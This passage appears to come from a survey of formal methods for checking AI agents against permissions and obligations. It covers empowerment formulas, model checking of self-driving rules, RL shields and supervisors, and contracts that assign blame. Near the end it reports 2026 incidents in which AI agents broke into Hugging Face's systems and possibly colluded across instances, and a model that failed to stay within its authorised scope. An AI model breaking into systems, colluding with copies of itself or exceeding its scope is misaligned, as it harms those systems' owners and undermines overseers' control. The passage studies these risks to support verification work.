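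One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the same 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than when the assistant considered only the user. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the assistant owes more to the user than to the bystander, which a measure of options cannot settle.

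A sum can also sacrifice one person completely. Suppose that blocking the hallway gives the user four bits and the bystander none, while another action gives the user two bits and the bystander one. The sum favours blocking the hallway, by 4 to 3. Heitzig and Potham want to protect the people with the least power, so they combine people's power by a different formula:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ),

where the sum is over all the people affected and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the formula protects those with little power. With ξ = 1, blocking the hallway scores about −0.09 and the other action about 0.42, so the formula favours the action that leaves the bystander a choice.

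They chose ξ = 1 in 2025 so that giving more power to one person who already had at least one bit could never justify taking away another person's last choice between two options. This protection does not extend to larger groups. If three people have one bit each, the formula counts reducing one of them to zero as an improvement if the other two each rise above two bits, which is a choice among more than four options. According to the 2026 paper, protecting a person's last bit against gains to k others requires 2^ξ − 1 to be at least k. For a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the robot would then consider almost only the least powerful person's power. Their only reported experiment had a single human, so it did not test this formula, and they leave trials with several real people to later work.

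## Checking AI systems against formal permissions

A designer can specify exactly what a robot may do and still build one that does something else. Checking for this in advance requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, a formula that states the permission, and a procedure for deciding whether the formula is true. In *model checking*, a program searches the states of one particular model, as Shi's program does for permissions to ensure and to admit. In *theorem proving*, a program derives conclusions that hold in every model satisfying a given set of rules.

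### From a driving rule to a verdict

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied the whole process to the traffic rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for how self-driving cars should behave. They translated four of the six rules into Horty's logic, in which an agent ought to see to whatever all its undominated actions ensure, and judged the other two too vague to translate.

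Translating these rules into formulas is harder than it looks. Under the third rule, right-of-way is "given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first obliged each car to see to it that it does not proceed unless all the others have given way. But a car sliding on a wet road cannot stop, so this formula would oblige it to make all the others give way. They therefore changed the obligation to "if the car is not given right-of-way, it does not proceed". The new formula seems to have the same consequence, because it is equivalent to "the car is given right-of-way or it does not proceed". They also noticed that every car could obey by standing still, so they added a group obligation to give right-of-way to somebody. As in the doorway example, the group's obligation does not determine who should go.

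The sixth rule says that a car changing lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap. Mobileye wanted to allow assertive driving without allowing aggressive driving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define conservative driving as not proceeding until the others give right-of-way, and then distinguish two permissions:

- *Assertive*: the car may act in a way that does not deliberately ensure conservative driving.
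- *Aggressive*: the car may deliberately ensure that its driving is not conservative.

Their model is a highway controller that Alain Girault published in 2004, redrawn as a small network of states such as "on the highway" and "collision". Each transition has a weight, and the weights along a run determine the run's value. To check whether the car has an obligation, the program takes three steps:

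1. For each action now open to the car, find the best and worst values of the runs that start with it.
2. Discard an action if its best value is below the worst value of some other action.
3. Use an existing model checker to test whether every run that starts with a remaining action has the required property.

The car has the obligation if the answer is yes for every remaining action, and it has a permission if it has no obligation to the contrary.

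The table gives the verdicts at the point where the car passes the entry to the highway. In the original model, a reckless driver can cause a collision from almost any state. In the modified model, a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive.

| Property | Original model | Modified, weights favour yielding | Modified, refusing to yield is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
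| Ought to avoid a collision in the next step | no | yes | no |
| May drive assertively | yes | no | yes |
| May drive aggressively | no | no | yes |

The first column appears to match what Mobileye wanted, but the car has the assertive permission only trivially. Every run from this state in the original model is conservative, so the car has no alternative to conservative driving and therefore cannot ensure it *deliberately*. Under each set of weights in the modified model, the car has either both the assertive and aggressive permissions or neither.

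### What the verdict depends on

In this method, a car has an obligation if the actions that fulfil it are best under the designer's weights. The check therefore tests whether the designer's rules agree with those weights. It cannot show that the weights are morally right, or that the car will do what it ought to do.

The permission is also weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest when they explain it as meaning that the car can ensure the result without violating an obligation. The absence of a contrary obligation shows only that some optimal action leaves the result possible, which is Shi's weak permission to admit. In the original model, an ambulance has permission to reach the exit within four steps, although another driver could hit it before it got there. To express a permission to ensure the result, the formula must include the car's agency a second time, as the aggressive permission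 does.

The second step of the procedure is cruder than Horty's definition because it does not compare actions separately for each choice by another agent. In the earlier example, gambling beats declining by 2 whichever way another agent places the coin, so Horty's definition rules out declining. The program would keep both actions because their ranges of values overlap. It can therefore miss obligations and report extra permissions.

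The model of the other drivers matters at least as much. In the original model, the car is obligated never to collide only in the state where it has safely given up trying to enter, because in the other states none of its actions can rule out another driver's recklessness. The obligation fails even assuming that no collision ever happens, because the car's own action still does not guarantee this. Girault's result was that no collisions occur if all cars use his controller, so the drivers can ensure safety here only together.

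RSS also holds a car responsible only for accidents it is involved in. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this lets a car help cause accidents between others, for example by braking repeatedly until the driver behind also brakes and gets hit from the rear. Their argument relies on a theorem about deliberative STIT, that refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. So if a car need not refrain from bringing about such an accident, it may bring it about.

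The theorem does not cover the driver who brakes repeatedly, because in STIT, bringing about an accident means guaranteeing one, and repeated braking only makes an accident more likely. A rule that covered this driver would have to prohibit some actions that leave an accident possible without guaranteeing it. It could not prohibit all such actions, since almost any action on a road leaves an accident possible.

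### What checking and complying cost

The running time of the check grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Conditional obligations take longer to check, because the program has to follow the possible runs until it is clear which ones meet the condition.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. They replaced dominance with expected value and considered the agent's whole *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each state, rather than only its next action. Their largest model had 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor for the seven formulas whose times they list. This is fast, but the model represents a cart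 balancing a pole, a standard exercise in control theory. The model is also an approximation built from recorded runs, so the verdicts apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

They also measured how much utility the agent loses by complying. A simulated drone had to fly hazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and its fastest route passed over a playground. With no restriction, its expected utility was 142. When it had to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, the best of their methods kept its utility at almost 120. Another method raised the probability to nearly 1, but the drone's utility fell below 110.

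Under the logic's definition of obligation, the unrestricted drone is not obliged to avoid the playground, because the policy that maximises its reward almost always crosses the playground. The designers have to impose the obligation from outside. Makarova and Abbas (2025) acknowledge the difficulty in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If obligations come from maximising value, an imposed obligation must come from some second, unstated reward. To specify that reward, the designers would need to know which histories are best, which is what they wanted to learn from the logic of obligation.

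Makarova and Abbas avoid the problem in practice by looking for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula. Their algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, a policy that no single change of action improves. They tested it on models with four and six states. In the hardest test, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 trials.

### Proofs and supervisors

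Model checking applies to one controller at a time. A designer who wants to know whether some obligations follow from others, regardless of the controller, needs a theorem prover. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello worked on this for ethical robots in 2005, using a simplified version of Horty's logic. A later workbench called LogiKEy represents deontic logics in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant, so that users can try different logics on the same rules. Researchers have begun to draw on LogiKEy for language models. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) cites it in work on verifiable reasoning by such models. A proof that the rules are consistent does not show that a particular robot follows them.

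A theorem prover can also work while the agent is acting. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) describe a *normative supervisor* placed between a trained agent and its actions. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception can override a general rule, to work out which norms are currently in force. The agent otherwise follows its learned behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues chose this logic partly because it makes the norms easy to change. They also want the supervisor to handle situations in which no action complies, like that of Wright's driver at the stop sign in front of a military base.

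A supervisor can restrict an agent without teaching it anything. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a similar device, a *shield* that blocks any action that would violate an obligation, in 24 randomly generated grids. With some initial guesses about the rewards, agents that learned only to increase their reward never broke the obligation while the shield was in place. Without it, their policies would have complied with an average probability below 0.2, although the obligation required more than 0.75. Designers who rely on a supervisor therefore have to keep it running.

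The alternative is to use norms in training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld 2022) uses the supervisor to determine when to punish the learning agent, and reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. The method does not work for every set of norms, and *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) analyses its limits and proposes supplementing it by counting violations. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan 2024) minimises penalties for violations instead. Its case studies include exceptions and *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which apply once another obligation has been broken, as in Chisholm's puzzle.

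A program can also learn the permissions themselves. In a traffic example from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a vehicle can stay or advance, and the program learns from demonstrations to what degree each move is permitted. A written rule removes moves that conflict with other vehicles, and the training penalises situations in which no move is permitted. The program is also trained to treat a move as impermissible if the demonstrators could have made it but did not. However, people often decline to do things they are permitted to do, so their behaviour alone is poor evidence of what is prohibited. For example, a driver who politely waits at a clear junction would teach the program that advancing is forbidden.

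### Contracts that assign blame

All these methods judge one agent and treat the others as part of its surroundings. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, check two agents together against a contract. At each step, each party selects a set of actions that it attempts or allows, and an action succeeds only if both parties have selected it. The contract can contain three kinds of norm, each with party p as its subject:

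| Norm for action a | Broken when | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | a does not succeed | p if it did not attempt a, otherwise the other party |
| Prohibition | a succeeds | p |
| Permission | p attempts a and the other party does not allow it | the other party |

A permission in this sense is close to a Hohfeldian claim, because it gives the other party a duty not to interfere. Suppose each robot at the doorway has permission to pass, and a robot that waits lets the other pass. If both go, each has blocked a permitted attempt, so both are to blame for the collision. Under Horty's theory, both acted permissibly. The contract removes that responsibility gap, but the robots still have to decide who waits, and both can wait forever without breaking it.

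A contract that obliges i to go in the first round and j to go in the second solves this. If i does not go in the first round, i is to blame. If i goes and j gets in its way, j is to blame.

Contracts can also include second chances. In the main example, two robots must lift packages together, and a robot that does not help at first must help at the next step. If it then helps, the contract is satisfied, but the robot's *mistake score* rises by one. Sometimes nobody is to blame for a violation, as when a contract both obliges and forbids a party to do the same thing. Kharraz and colleagues describe their notion of blame as causal and leave out intention and moral responsibility.

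To check a contract, the program represents each party as a finite machine and the contract as a network of states, some of which stand for violations. It then combines the machines with the network and tests whether the parties can reach a violation. The network grows in proportion to the contract's length if the contract is simple, and exponentially if its clauses depend on patterns of earlier events. The method covers only two parties, who act simultaneously and whose possible behaviour the designer already knows.

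### Agents built on language models

Such a machine is much harder to write down for an agent that runs on a language model. The car's controller has a handful of named actions, but an agent that can write messages and code has an enormous number, and two messages that differ by a word may have very different effects. A strong permission covers every action of a certain kind, so a designer who cannot list the actions can hardly verify the permission.

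Recent work does more limited checks while the agents are running. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that inspects the messages exchanged by negotiating agents and repairs those that break a protocol. According to the paper, this is faster than full model checking, which would prove something about every possible state, but it gives weaker guarantees. A message check can enforce a rule such as "no offer above the agreed limit", but it cannot establish that a series of acceptable messages will never lead to an unacceptable deal.

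*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) starts from simulations of agents in business settings. Because simulations provide only statistical confidence, it proposes a formal language for stating what an agent must do over time. The language can also express that the agent's current state involves a certain business concept. It has no operator for permission, so a rule that an agent may not do something has to be written as a statement that the agent never does it. The result of a check also depends on a program that extracts the concepts from the agent's actions and observations. If that program misses a customer's name, a rule about customer data can appear to be satisfied when it is not.

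### Choices that are not independent

Agents that run copies of the same model may violate the independence that STIT assumes. If the two robots at the doorway always make the same choice, they can collide or both wait, but neither can pass. A check that assumed independence would still report that i could pass if it went.

Correlation also changes the probability of a collision. If the robots go as often as in the doorway game's third equilibrium but always make the same choice, it rises from 4/9 to 2/3. Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the chance and uncertainty in the environment, so their results depend on describing such correlations correctly.

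If an action ensures a result, it still does so when the agents' choices are correlated, because it works whatever the others do. For example, waiting prevents a collision whether or not j is a copy of i. But verdicts about what an action leaves possible, or about what is likely, can be wrong when choices are correlated. Suppose a barrier gives way only if two agents attack it at once, and each attacks one time in a hundred. Independent agents would break it once in ten thousand tries, but agents that always choose alike would break it once in a hundred.

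Communication has a similar effect, since agents that exchange messages can coordinate on joint actions that would be unlikely coincidences in a model without messages. This can be useful, because the robots could agree on who goes first, but it also means that checking each agent separately is not enough.

Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the need to limit both what each agent does and what agents cause together. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether instances of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of another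 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A designer cannot check whether an agent stays within its scope unless somebody has specified that scope. But limits on single agents do not cover harm that only their combined actions cause, as when two factories each discharge an amount that would be harmless alone. The specification must therefore also state which joint results are unacceptable, and the check must include agents that coordinate.
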